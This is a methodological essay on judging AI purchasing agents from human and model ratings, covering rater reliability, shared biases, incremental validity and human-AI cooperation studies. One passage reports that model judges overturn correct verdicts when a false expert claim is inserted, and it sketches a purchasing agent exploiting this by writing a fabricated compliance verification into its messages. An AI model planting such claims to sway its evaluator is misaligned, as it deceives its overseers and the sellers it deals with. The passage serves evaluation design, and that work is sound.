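The twelve ratings average 4, and their squared distances from 4 add up to 20. Replacing every rating with its agent's average gives four 5s, four 4s and four 3s, whose squared distances from 4 add up to 8. Differences between agents therefore account for 8 ÷ 20, or 40 per cent, of the total. The same calculation works for observers and negotiations. For a combination, such as agent and observer, it uses the average for each pair, then subtracts the amounts already counted for agents and observers separately.

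| Source | Share | What it looks like in the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 40% | A averages 5 and C averages 3 |
| Observer | 15% | Observer 1 averages 4.5 and observer 2 averages 3.5 |
| Negotiation | 15% | Chairs average 4.5 and desks 3.5 |
| Agent and observer | 10% | The observers are two points apart on B, but level on C |
| Agent and negotiation | 10% | B drops two points from chairs to desks, and A doesn't drop |
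| Observer and negotiation | 0% | Both observers rate the desk negotiations one point lower |
| Everything else | 10% | Mostly error, as far as anyone can tell |

These shares describe only the twelve ratings. Generalizability theory, a set of methods for estimating several sources of variance at once, also accounts for chance. Its estimates for both of the 10 per cent combinations would be zero, because they are no larger than leftover error alone would produce. A real study needs far more agents and raters.

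Observer 1's generosity doesn't affect the ranking in this example because both observers rate every agent. If observer 1 had read only B's transcripts and observer 2 only A's, B would have averaged 5 and A 4.5, and the company would have ranked them the wrong way round. Sellers' ratings usually have this problem, since most sellers will have met only one of the 40 agents. Assigning sellers to agents at random keeps differences in severity from systematically favouring any type of agent, but these differences still add noise.

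### How well supervisors agree

Inter-rater reliability is the share of variance in ratings that a second rater of the same conduct would reproduce. Researchers usually estimate it by correlating two people's ratings of the same employees.

The best-known figure for agreement between raters comes from *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996), which combined earlier studies and found that two supervisors' ratings of overall job performance correlated .52 on average. Peers appeared to agree less than supervisors did. In every comparison, a single rater was more consistent than two raters were with each other, so sellers can disagree a lot on a questionnaire even when each seller's own answers are consistent.

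Conway and Huffcutt (1997), in *Psychometric Properties of Multisource Performance Ratings*, estimated the reliability of ratings at .50 for supervisors, .37 for peers and .30 for subordinates. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) gave a higher estimate for supervisors, .65, after combining 132 samples with a method that stops a few very large studies from dominating the result. The estimate was .57 for managers and .68 for other employees, and the study recommends using figures for the particular job instead of one overall average.

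That advice matters even more for purchasing agents. A supervisor may watch an employee for months, whereas a seller sees one negotiation, so sellers could easily agree less than supervisors do. But a program may behave more consistently than an employee. The company should get at least two ratings of each agent and calculate the reliability itself.

### What averaging does

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters when r is the reliability of one:

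reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one seller's rating has a reliability of .40, the average of four sellers' ratings of an agent has a reliability of 4 × .40 ÷ (1 + 3 × .40) = 1.6 ÷ 2.2 = .73.

Unreliable ratings also make a cooperation test look weaker than it is. The attenuation formula says by how much:

observed validity = true validity × √reliability

The "true" correlation is the one the test would have with the average rating from an unlimited number of similar raters. If it is .50, the company will observe a correlation of about .50 × √.40 = .32 if one seller rates each agent, and .50 × √.73 = .43 if four do.

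| Sellers per agent | Reliability of the average | Observed validity if the true value is .50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .40 | .32 |
| 2 | .57 | .38 |
| 4 | .73 | .43 |
| 10 | .87 | .47 |

Increasing the number of sellers from one to four raises the observed validity by .11, but increasing it from four to ten adds only .04.

Researchers can also reverse the formula, dividing the observed .32 by √.40 to recover .50. This correction makes the estimate larger but no more certain. With 40 agents, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0 to .57 before the correction and from about 0 to .90 after it, even if the company knows the reliability exactly. The result also depends on which reliability figure the company uses, since an observed validity of .30 becomes .42 with the 1996 figure for supervisors and .37 with the 2024 one.

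### Biases that raters share

Raters can agree because they are all making the same mistake, but the two formulas treat whatever raters agree on as the truth. Suppose conduct accounts for 30 per cent of the variance in individual sellers' ratings, and a writing style that every seller likes accounts for another 10 per cent. Style and conduct are unrelated, and the remaining 60 per cent differs from seller to seller. Two sellers' ratings then correlate .40, as before.

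A test that measures style perfectly and conduct not at all would correlate √.10 = .32 with one seller's ratings. Averaging four sellers' ratings cuts the 60 per cent to 15 but leaves the shared 40 per cent unchanged, so the correlation rises to √(.10 ÷ .55) = .43. With an unlimited number of sellers it would reach .50. These are the same numbers as in the example of a test with a true validity of .50, so the company could not discover that its cooperation test measures style by adding sellers or correcting for attenuation.

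### One negotiation or several

Adding raters also does little about an agent's good and bad days. Suppose that 40 per cent of the variance in ratings comes from how an agent generally behaves, 20 per cent from how it behaved in one particular negotiation, and 40 per cent from the rater and error. If four observers read one transcript per agent, the rater's part falls to 10 per cent but the negotiation's part stays at 20. As a measure of how the agent generally behaves, their average has a reliability of

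.40 ÷ (.40 + .20 + .10) = .57

Forty observers of the same transcript would only raise this to .66. Four sellers who each negotiated with the agent separately would do better, because both parts shrink:

.40 ÷ (.40 + .05 + .10) = .73

The usual statistics can hide this. Ratings from observers who read the same transcript would correlate .60, so the Spearman–Brown formula would give the average of four such ratings a reliability of .86. That figure is correct for measuring how the agent behaved in that negotiation, but the company wants to know how it will behave in the next one.

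Running a purchasing agent again is cheaper than having an employee repeat a month's work. If the budget allows four ratings per agent, the company should normally get one rating for each of four negotiations. It is still worth having two observers read some of the transcripts, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a low rating reflects a bad negotiation or a severe rater.

### Whether disagreement is error

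Psychologists disagree about whether all of this variation between raters is error. Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, argued that not all of it is, because raters differ systematically and systematic differences are not random error. Correlations between raters could therefore make ratings seem either more or less reliable than they are.

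Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, replied that this argument confuses whether ratings are reproducible (reliability) with what they measure (validity). They added that accepting it would leave psychologists with no usable model of measurement for ratings or for much else.

In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues examined how much the estimated reliability of supervisors' ratings depends on whether differences between raters are treated as error or as real information. In two samples, of 392 and 342 employees, more than 49 per cent of the variance in ratings was related to the rater, and more than 27 per cent reflected an employee's general performance. Counting even a moderate part of the rater variance as real information raised the estimated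 reliability considerably. The researchers couldn't tell from their data how much to count, so they used an approximation from research on assessment centres, where trained assessors watch candidates perform exercises.

Two supervisors may rate the same employee differently because one sees the employee with clients and the other in logistics, and both may be right. Provisional estimates of agreement between raters are around .8 in fields such as healthcare and occupational safety, where two raters typically watch the same person at the same time. If that figure holds up, a good part of the disagreement elsewhere could come from raters having seen different things.

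Researchers can check why sellers rate a purchasing agent differently, because every negotiation has a transcript. If one seller gives the agent a 6 and another gives it a 3, two observers can read both transcripts. If they also rate the second negotiation lower, the agent probably behaved worse there. If they see no difference, the sellers probably differ in severity, interests or standards. Even a justified low rating is partly noise when the company only wants to predict how an agent treats sellers in general, so Schmidt and colleagues' approach suits that purpose. That approach would be a poor reason to dismiss the seller's complaint, though.

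### Raters in different roles

People in different roles agree less than people in the same one. Conway and Huffcutt found average correlations of .34 between supervisors and peers and .22 between supervisors and subordinates. Part of the reason is that each group is unreliable, which a version of the attenuation formula can remove:

supervisors and peers: .34 ÷ √(.50 × .37) = .79

supervisors and subordinates: .22 ÷ √(.50 × .30) = .57

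Supervisors and peers therefore seem to view an employee in much the same way, but a lot of disagreement among individual raters obscures this. Supervisors and subordinates differ more in their views.

Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, tried to separate the effect of the rater's role from that of the individual rater. They analysed two large sets of ratings of managers by their bosses, peers and subordinates, and by the managers themselves. On average, the individual rater accounted for 55 per cent of the variance and the rater's role for 22 per cent. Particular skills, such as leadership, accounted for 7 per cent, and general performance on which all the roles agreed for 3.5 per cent.

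The figure of 22 per cent for roles is disputed. An earlier analysis had attributed about 8 per cent to roles, and *The moderating influence of job performance dimensions on convergence*, a meta-analysis, suggested that raters at the same level disagree as much as raters at different levels. Hoffman and colleagues attribute the difference to the statistical models in the earlier work, which they think counted some of the roles' share as general performance. All of these analyses attribute a large share to the individual rater, so a company that has one seller and one manager rate each agent can't tell whether the ratings differ because of the raters' roles or because of the individuals themselves.

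Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008), in *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space*, argue that the views of raters in different roles may be about equally valid and that researchers should stop treating the differences as bias. In their sample of 520 managers, ratings of the same quality by people in different roles correlated only .18 on average, while one person's ratings of different qualities correlated .81. A halo effect could equally explain the .81 correlation, so the sample alone doesn't show that raters in each role had seen something real.

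### The same facts from two sides

There is better evidence that a person's side in a dispute changes what they consider fair. In experiments that Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) describe, researchers randomly assigned people to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides read the same case file, but plaintiffs tended to predict a higher award from the judge than defendants did, and to consider a higher settlement fair. Since the assignment was random, the role itself must have caused these differences.

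Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review this research and conclude that the bias arises because people give more weight to the facts that help their own side. They also conclude that the bias is an important cause of failed negotiations, and that measures to reduce it led to fewer failures. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found a similar bias when people bargained under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money.

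Experienced negotiators also tend to judge fairness in their own favor. Babcock and Loewenstein report this bias among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, although people in a real dispute may also overstate their case on purpose. People can show the bias even when their own money isn't at stake. Stark and Milyavsky note that earlier research found it among lawyers and law students acting for a client. A purchasing manager acting for a company is in a similar position.

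Suppose a seller and a manager both know that an agent paid $62 a chair, that another buyer paid $75 last spring, and that a discount catalogue lists similar chairs at $58. The seller compares the price with $75 and rates the terms 3, while the manager compares it with $58 and rates them 6. Asking 20 more sellers would give the company a more precise estimate of how sellers see the price, but it wouldn't reduce the disagreement between sellers and the manager.

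These experiments were about fair amounts of money, so they bear mainly on questions about terms and less on questions about specific incidents.

A constant gap between managers' and sellers' ratings, like a uniform penalty for being an AI, doesn't distort comparisons between agents if every agent gets the same mix of raters. But if mostly managers rate some agents and mostly sellers rate others, the first group will look fairer on price even if both groups behaved the same way.

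### When to average

The company can safely average ratings from people in the same role who answered the same question about comparable negotiations. It should compare the results for sellers and managers before combining them, to check whether the test only predicts who gets the money.

Combining the two roles can be useful, though. In the earlier example, a high price raised sellers' ratings and lowered managers' ratings equally, so averaging one seller's rating with one manager's cancels the effect of price. The useless test's correlation with the ratings falls from .20 to zero, and the real test's rises from .20 to .28. The cancellation is exact only if both roles react equally strongly to price and the managers have read the transcripts. If managers care half as much about price as sellers do, half of the sellers' bias remains in the sum. The company should therefore also report the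 coefficient for each role separately.

When raters judge whether terms are fair, their disagreement is part of the result. If sellers give an average rating of 3 and managers give an average of 6, reporting a combined average of 4.5 would misrepresent both groups.

The spread of ratings within one role can also be informative about an agent. Suppose ten sellers give one agent nine 7s and a 1, and another agent six 6s and four 7s. Both average 6.4. The first agent may have invented a quote in one negotiation, or it may have met one very harsh rater. The company can check by reading that transcript. If an agent's ratings split evenly between high and low, it is worth checking whether the low ones come from a particular kind of seller, such as small firms with a deadline, because an agent that exploits only desperate sellers could have a respectable average.

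Sellers' ratings of the other agents show how much ratings normally vary. Ten ratings are enough to find a transcript worth reading, but too few to establish that one agent is less consistent than another.

### Language models as substitute raters

A language model can read thousands of transcripts, so it could be useful as a substitute for some human raters. In the check for the MIT negotiation competition, a model's ratings correlated .58 with those of the people who had negotiated. How good that is depends on how reliable the people's ratings were. If one person's rating has a reliability of .40, even a model that reproduced the raters' shared view perfectly would correlate only √.40 = .63 with it, so .58 would be excellent. If the reliability were .80, that perfect model would correlate .89, and .58 would be mediocre. Researchers who report how well a model agrees with people should therefore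 also report how well the people agree with one another.

Model judges' ratings can correlate well with human ratings and still have biases that people don't, such as the bias toward flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. Running the same model ten times averages out random variation but leaves the bias in place, so the ten runs are closer to one rater answering ten times than to ten raters.

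Model judges also defer to false claims, even when they can check the facts. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, four models judged whether AI agents had completed tasks such as fixing software or moving files, and could run code and inspect the results. The researchers then added a one-sentence claim that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40 per cent of the correct verdicts, depending on the model and the task. Even an offhand remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten.

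The two strongest judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, reversed their verdicts more often when they had investigated for longer. This could be because hard cases both take longer and leave more doubt. In about 70 per cent of their harmful reversals, they had investigated much as before and reached the right conclusion, then changed the verdict to match the expert's.

A purchasing agent could take advantage of this by writing "your compliance team has verified our other quote" in one of its messages. In the study, the false claim had roughly half as much effect when the researchers put it in the middle of the record instead of in the judge's instructions. Judgments of good faith may be more vulnerable than the verdicts in the study, where every task had a right answer that a program could check. The false claim seemed to affect verdicts less where checking was easier, though the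 researchers didn't measure this directly.

Warning the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable prevents some errors but also some corrections. For Sonnet 4.6, a one-line warning cut the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18 to 5 per cent, and the share of wrong verdicts that the added sentence corrected from 30 to 12 per cent. Removing outside reviews from the file makes the warning unnecessary, but the agent's own claims have to stay, because they may be the lies that the judge should catch.

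Having people check the model's ratings is a limited safeguard, because they can miss many errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants caught 82 per cent of the errors that amounted to a misspelt number, but only 31 per cent of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Spotting bad faith in a negotiation is probably more like catching the second kind of error. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, and offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

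Beck and colleagues also warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate the quality of their work when they have all seen the same suggestion. If a model rates an agent 6 and five people then approve that rating, the company has far fewer than six independent opinions. People should therefore rate a sample of transcripts before they see the model's ratings. The company can then insert a false claim into a random half of those transcripts, have the model rate them all again, and count how many ratings change in each half.

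## When ratings add to objective results

When a seller rates a purchasing agent, the company already knows the price, the delivery date and whether the order arrived. Ratings take up sellers' time, so they are worth collecting only if they add information that these records lack. The company can check whether adding ratings to the records improves forecasts of later events, such as whether sellers deal with the agent again. It can also check whether the cooperation test still predicts ratings among agents that got similar results.

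### Forecasting who comes back

Suppose the company counts, six months later, what share of each agent's sellers have dealt with it again. Across agents, this share correlates .30 with results (the prices that sellers received) and .40 with average ratings. Results and ratings correlate .50 with each other. Results alone then explain .30², or 9 per cent, of the variance in dealing again. Results and ratings together explain

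(.30² + .40² − 2 × .30 × .40 × .50) ÷ (1 − .50²) = .13 ÷ .75 = .17

The rise from 9 to 17 per cent is the ratings' incremental validity, the improvement in prediction from adding them to a measure already in use.

Ratings that only repeated the results would also predict dealing again, because good prices raise both the ratings and the chance of dealing again. Their correlation with dealing again would be .50 × .30 = .15. Putting .15 into the formula in place of .40 gives exactly .09, so those ratings would add nothing. A correlation between ratings and a later event is therefore evidence of extra information only if it exceeds the correlation that the results alone would produce.

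If the correlation were only .05, the formula would give .10, a slight improvement, but only because the ratings would get a negative weight. At the same price, sellers would be less likely to return to agents they had rated highly. The company should therefore check the direction of the effect as well as the size of the improvement.

Ratings alone explain 16 per cent of the variance, and adding results to them explains only about one percentage point more. In this example, a company that could use only one measure to predict repeat business would choose the ratings.

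A study of 40 agents is too small for such a finding to be reliable, though, because it would have only about an even chance of detecting the rise from 9 to 17 per cent. The company would need about 80 agents for an 80 per cent chance.

### A later event that is independent of the rater

The calculation can mislead if the same sellers supply both the ratings and the later event. A seller who was in a good mood, or who likes dealing with software, may give a high rating and also come back, whatever the agent did.

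Suppose that, for a single seller,

rating = .5 × conduct + .5 × liking + error

dealing again = .4 × conduct + .4 × liking + error

where liking is the seller's own attitude and has nothing to do with conduct. The two correlate .20 + .20 = .40, but half of that comes from liking. If one group of sellers rates the agents and the company counts how many of a different group come back, only the .20 from conduct remains. With the other two correlations unchanged, which is plausible if each agent pays all its sellers similar prices, the ratings would raise the explained variance from 9 per cent to only 9.3 per cent.

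Splitting the sellers this way is easy, since each agent already deals with several. But it doesn't correct for a liking that all the sellers share. If everyone enjoys an agent's warm messages, one group will rate the agent highly and the other will come back to it, and the company will have predicted repeat business without learning much about how fairly the agent deals.

Broken agreements are a better test of that if the company takes them from its delivery and payment records, because an agent's charm doesn't affect whether a payment was late. Complaints fall in between, because sellers who dislike an agent are probably quicker to complain. Counting only complaints that someone has checked and upheld reduces this problem, but a pleasant agent may still escape complaints it deserves.

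### Holding the result constant

The other check concerns the cooperation test itself. If the test predicts ratings only because it predicts prices, the correlation should disappear among agents that paid similar prices. With few agents, hardly any two will have paid exactly the same, so researchers calculate a partial correlation, which removes the part of both the test scores and the ratings that the result predicts:

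partial r = (r(test, rating) − r(test, result) × r(rating, result)) ÷ √((1 − r(test, result)²) × (1 − r(rating, result)²))

The calculation distinguishes the useless test from the real one in the discussion of outcome bias, although both correlated .20 with the ratings. The useless test also correlated .40 with the price, which correlated .50 with the ratings, so the numerator is .20 − .40 × .50 = 0. The real test did not correlate with the price, so its correlation with the ratings rises slightly, to .20 ÷ √.75 = .23.

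It works this well because conduct and price were unrelated in that example. In real negotiations, fair agents may pay more because they make concessions, and removing the effect of price then removes some of their good conduct too. Suppose that conduct correlates .60 with price, that the test correlates .50 with conduct, and that sellers' ratings are .6 × conduct + error, with no outcome bias at all. The test then correlates .30 with the ratings, and every bit of that is legitimate. It also correlates .30 with price, and price correlates .36 with the ratings, so the partial correlation is

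(.30 − .30 × .36) ÷ √((1 − .30²) × (1 − .36²)) = .192 ÷ .89 = .22

The correction has reduced a sound coefficient by more than a quarter. If the agents differed mainly in how much they conceded, so that conduct correlated .90 with price, the coefficient would fall to .08 and the company might discard a good test.

Holding the price constant can also do the opposite. A generous agent that normally pays $75 a chair might pay $70 because its seller was easygoing, while a stingy agent that normally pays $65 might also pay $70 because its seller was tough. If easygoing sellers also give kinder ratings, the comparison favors the generous agent for a reason unrelated to its conduct. Averaging over many sellers reduces this problem, since each agent then meets both kinds.

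Some outcome bias remains when the result is poorly recorded. For example, the seller's gain may depend on the price, the delivery date and the cost of storage, but the company may have recorded only the price. If the recorded price correlates .70 with the seller's gain, the useless test has a partial correlation of .11 instead of zero.

The company can avoid part of the trouble by controlling for circumstances that affect the result but that the agent didn't cause, such as the market price that week, the seller's deadline and the limit set by the purchasing manager. This won't remove outcome bias that comes from an agent's own habit of overpaying, so it makes sense to report the coefficient with and without the price paid as an additional control. If the test correlates .30 with ratings after controlling for circumstances and .22 after controlling for the price paid as well, it is probably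 predicting more than prices. A fall from .30 to zero is harder to interpret, because a test that predicts only prices and a test of willingness to concede could both produce it.

### The Coins experiments

In 2022, McKee and colleagues made one of the clearest comparisons of ratings and results. Their agents were small programs trained by trial and error, and they couldn't bargain in words. But the design is still useful because the researchers controlled how considerate and how skilled the agents were.

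Two players moved around a room of 11 by 11 squares for one minute, collecting coins in their two colours. When a player took a coin of the other's colour, the other player lost two points. A player could always gain by taking the nearest coin, but the pair did best if each took only coins of their own colour.

The researchers trained selfish agents to value only their own reward and prosocial agents to value the other player's reward as much as their own. They then made a clumsy version of each, which made about half of its moves at random, for a total of four agents. Participants rated the prosocial agents as warmer than the selfish ones, and the skilled agents as more competent than the clumsy ones.

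In Study 1, 101 people played 12 rounds, three with each agent, and earned 10 cents a point. After every round they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent was, and after every second round they said which of the last two agents they preferred. Study 2 repeated this with 99 people but added two points to every outcome, so that nobody could lose points. In Study 3, which used the same payoffs, each of 301 people played one round with a single agent and then rated that agent. They learned only afterwards that they could play the next round either with the same agent or alone.

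McKee and colleagues compared how well three kinds of information predicted these preferences and choices. The table gives the Akaike information criterion, which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for extra predictors. Lower values are better, and they can be compared only within a column.

| Information used | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents the person had met | 1,662 | 1,609 | 373 |
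| The person's own score | 1,697 | 2,049 | 391 |
| Rated warmth and competence | 1,611 | 1,510 | 356 |

Ratings gave the best fit in every comparison. In Study 1, they explained about 44 per cent of the variation in preferences, compared with 36 per cent for the score. To check incremental validity, the researchers added ratings to a model that already contained the score, and its predictions improved. In Study 3, each additional unit of rated warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person would play with the agent again.

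Participants' written comments suggest what the scores didn't capture. Some were furious with the selfish agents, and one participant wanted to erase a selfish agent from the game. Others felt guilty about taking coins from prosocial agents that were easy to exploit, so a player could finish with a high score and still feel bad about how they played.

But the same person gave the rating and made the choice, usually within a minute or two. Study 3 rules out the possibility that people adjusted their ratings to justify a choice they knew was coming, but a passing mood or a general fondness for playing with computers could still affect both the rating and the choice.

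In Study 3, knowing which of the four agents a person had met explained about 19 per cent of the variation in their choice, while the ratings explained 24 per cent. Average ratings for each agent could never explain more than the 19 per cent, because everyone who met the same agent would have the same average. The ratings' advantage must therefore come from differences between people who met the same agent, which don't help a company compare its purchasing agents. The company needs to know whether average ratings would explain choices better than average scores, and four agents are too few to tell.

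Some of the ratings' advantage over the score may also be due to luck in the game. A one-minute score depends on where the coins appear and how well the person plays, as well as on the partner. Under the payoffs in Study 3, every coin the partner collected in its own colour earned the person two points, so a considerate partner was worth money. A person who noticed that an agent left their coins alone could have predicted the next round's earnings better than the last score alone could. In that case the rating helped because it measured the agent's conduct better, which is what a company would want it to do.

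### Good feelings and the next negotiation

Negotiation researchers have asked a similar question about subjective value, or how people feel about a negotiation. In the two-round experiment by Curhan and colleagues, people who felt better after Round 1 did better in Round 2, both individually and jointly. This held after the researchers controlled for Round 1's economic results, so feelings had incremental validity. The economic results were not associated with wanting to deal with the same counterpart again.

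The effects may last much longer than one experiment. Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009), in *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, followed people who had negotiated job offers. Those who reported higher subjective value were more satisfied with their pay and their jobs a year later, and were less inclined to leave. The economic terms they had negotiated had no apparent effect on any of these.

The year between the two sets of answers rules out a passing mood as the explanation, but a cheerful temperament could have raised both. Also, people who intend to leave don't always do so. The study is good evidence that feelings about a negotiation can predict later attitudes when the terms don't, but it can't establish that treating candidates well makes them stay.

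Feelings can also predict worse results. Becker and Curhan (2018), in *The Dark Side of Subjective Value in Sequential Negotiations*, studied people who negotiated with one counterpart and soon afterwards with a different one. In a laboratory study of students and a field study of employees, people who reported higher subjective value in one negotiation tended to get a worse economic result in the next. Pride explained part of the effect among the students and all of it among the employees, but anger did not explain it in either group.

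The employees worked for a shipping company and negotiated fuel prices, according to MIT News' *When negotiating, pride goeth before destruction*. Curhan's explanation is that people who credit a success to their own skill may let their guard down. The effect didn't last overnight. He suggests that negotiators ask themselves after each negotiation what went well and what they would do differently.

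These findings are compatible because the earlier research found a benefit among people who met the same counterpart again. A seller who feels good about a purchasing agent may be more open with that agent next time, which may benefit both sides. But the same seller may be overconfident when meeting a different buyer and give away too much.

The company should therefore decide in advance whose later behavior it wants to predict. The seller's next deal with somebody else is a poor choice because it depends on the seller's pride. The order of negotiations can also affect the results. If sellers meet agent A in the morning and agent B in the afternoon, a good experience with A could get B a better price, so B's results would partly reflect A's conduct. Leaving a day between negotiations should prevent this, and randomising the order would at least spread the effect evenly.

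Attig and colleagues expect good experiences with an AI partner to accumulate too, so that a series of tasks in which the partner seems cooperative gradually produces a sense of being a team. Testing this would require following the same people and agents over many tasks, which would also test whether a rating after one encounter predicts anything about the tenth.

### High scores and unpopular partners

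Ratings and objective results also diverge in ordinary work. *On the Interchangeability of Objective and Subjective Measures of Employee Performance* (Bommer, Johnson and colleagues, 1995) combined earlier studies and found an average correlation of .39 between the two, after correcting for measurement error, which means they share about 15 per cent of their variance. The correlation was considerably higher when both measured the same thing, such as how much an employee produced.

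Ratings that correlate weakly with objective results may add information, but the weak correlation doesn't show that they do, because random ratings would also be uncorrelated with results. In Project Deal, fairness ratings hardly reflected which model had represented a person, but that doesn't mean they reflected something deeper. The only way to find out is to check whether the ratings are related to some further event or record.

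In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), 287 people worked with AI partners to intercept moving targets for a shared score. One agent, called Ignorant, chased the most profitable targets even if the person was already heading for them. Another, called Omit, used the same search method but left alone any target the person was pursuing.

Ranking the agents by team score would have missed most of what people cared about. Teams with the Ignorant agent scored highest when there were few targets and close to the highest when there were many, but people chose it over another partner only 20 per cent of the time with few targets and 23 per cent with many. Teams with the Omit agent scored about as well, and people chose it 65 per cent of the time with few targets and 62 per cent with many.

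Mayer and colleagues then tried to predict which of two partners each person would choose. Guessing would be right half the time. A model using game records was right 62 per cent of the time, and one using eight ratings was right 84 per cent of the time with few targets and 81 per cent with many. As in the Coins experiments, the same people supplied the ratings and the choices, and one rating was how much fun the agent was to play with.

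The records also help explain people's choice of partner. Neither player's score had a noteworthy effect on the choice, but people preferred partners whose scores were similar to their own, and when targets were scarce they avoided partners that snatched targets from them. A computer can count how often an agent snatches targets, so better records can provide part of what ratings add to a final score.

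*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) found a similar divergence in the card game Hanabi. Each of 241 people played four games with one AI partner and four with another, then rated the teamwork. They earned a dollar for each point of their average score, so they had reason to care about it. Yet scores correlated .35 with the teamwork rating, and .20 when the researchers left out a program that made random moves. Without that program, scoring ten points higher, out of a possible 25, went with a teamwork rating only two points higher, out of 35.

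People did react to blunders. They could press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable, and 43 per cent of the presses that followed an AI playing a card came after it played one that, given the information it had, clearly wouldn't fit. Agents also got lower ratings if they more often threw away cards that their information showed were useful. Such moves may affect a partner's trust more than they affect the final score, so the ratings did add information, though largely about competence. A cooperation test validated against these ratings could therefore select agents that avoid obvious mistakes.

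The evidence is weaker in an earlier study of Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, had 80 people play with nine agents trained by reinforcement learning. The ratings mostly followed the scores, with exceptions, including an agent that people rated more highly than a similar one although it didn't score higher. The researchers collected ratings because people can make up for a weak agent by doing the work themselves, and then the team's score doesn't show how much of a burden the agent was.

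### People who report cooperation that didn't happen

Ratings can also miss what the score misses. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested four AI agents with 36 people in two Overcooked kitchens. In one kitchen, making soup required both players, while in the other, either player could do everything alone.

The researchers counted an exchange as constructive cooperation if one player's action made the other's possible, the object ended up in a finished soup, and the players didn't just pass it back and forth. For example, one player might put an onion on the counter for the other to cook. The team's reward correlated .81 with the number of such exchanges in the first kitchen, where the players needed each other, but only .19 in the second, where they didn't. A team in the second kitchen could do well while its members ignored each other, and many did. Teams there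 averaged 1 to 2 constructive exchanges a round, compared with 7 to 12 in the first kitchen.

People in the second kitchen still tended to agree that the agent had responded to their attempts to work with it (3.33 on a scale from 1 to 5) and that it had tried to work with them (3.31). Both averages were significantly above the neutral 3. Yet the agents left unused between 70 and 98 per cent of the openings that people gave them, depending on the agent.

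The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Biswas and colleagues counted an onion on the counter as an opening whenever the partner could have used it, but some players may have put onions down without meaning to offer them. A player may also consider it cooperative to stay out of someone's way in a small kitchen, which the count doesn't include. The ratings did partly reflect what happened, since people rated the agents as more responsive in the kitchen where the players needed each other. But average ratings of 3.3 are close to neutral, and they don't show that the agents left most of the openings unused.

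*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) offers a measure of this kind for Hanabi. A computer can work out how likely a card is to fail if the player goes only by the cards in view and the literal content of the partner's hints, such as "these two are red". The convention gap is this expected failure rate minus the actual rate. If a player was expected to fail 40 per cent of the time but failed 15 per cent, the gap is 25 percentage points, and the partner's choice of hints probably conveyed more than their literal content.

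The gap between the literal risk of the cards people played and their actual failure rate was 26 points for pairs of people and 16 points for people playing with AI partners. With each of the three AI agents, the literal risk was about the same, between 38 and 41 per cent, but the actual failure rate ranged from 14 to 34 per cent. The researchers could therefore show without a questionnaire that the agents clearly differed in how well people could play with them. They caution that a larger gap doesn't by itself mean better cooperation.

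Both measures depend on knowing which actions are helpful. That is easier in cooking and card games than in a negotiation, but some of the same approach works there too. A company can count how often an agent left a direct question unanswered, or check whether each rival quote it mentioned existed. Ratings add less as the company records more of this behaviour.

### Deriving what ratings can add

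A small model puts these findings together. Suppose that every quantity has a standard deviation of 1, that conduct and style are unrelated, and that conduct correlates g with the result. Ratings and the later event depend on the same three things:

rating = a × conduct + b × result + c × style + error

later event = h × conduct + k × result + m × style + error

Now remove from both whatever the result predicts. The terms with b and k disappear, however strongly the result affects ratings or later events. Part of conduct disappears too, because the result reveals some of it, and a share of 1 − g² remains. If the errors are independent, which is the reason for using different sellers, what the rating and the later event still have in common is

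a × h × (1 − g²) + c × m

If this value is zero, the ratings add nothing to the objective results. A positive value means the ratings improve the forecast, although errors in them reduce the gain.

The conduct part is large only if raters notice conduct (a), conduct affects the later event (h), and the result does not already reveal conduct (g). If any of these conditions fails, the conduct part is close to zero. The style part is positive whenever style both raises ratings and brings about the later event, so ratings can pass the forecasting check without reflecting conduct at all.

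The table works through four cases in which conduct affects the later event with a weight of h = .5.

| Case | From conduct | From style |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers notice conduct (a = .6), price reveals little of it (g = .3), and the later event is broken agreements (m = 0) | .27 | 0 |
| The same, but price reveals nearly all of the conduct (g = .9) | .06 | 0 |
| Sellers miss most of the conduct (a = .1), and price reveals little of it (g = .3) | .05 | 0 |
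| The same, but sellers like a warm style (c = .4), and the later event is dealing again, which style encourages (m = .5) | .05 | .20 |

The total is .27 when sellers notice conduct and .25 when they miss most of it but enjoy pleasant messages. A company that looked only at repeat business could hardly tell the two groups apart. If it also tried to predict broken agreements, the second group's .25 would drop to .05.

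The share of variation in cooperation left for ratings to explain, 1 − g², differed widely between the two kitchens. Where players needed each other, reward and cooperation correlated at .81, which leaves 1 − .81², or 34 per cent. Where they could work alone, 96 per cent is left. But people there credited agents with more cooperation than was counted, so it is doubtful that a was large enough for ratings to explain much of it.

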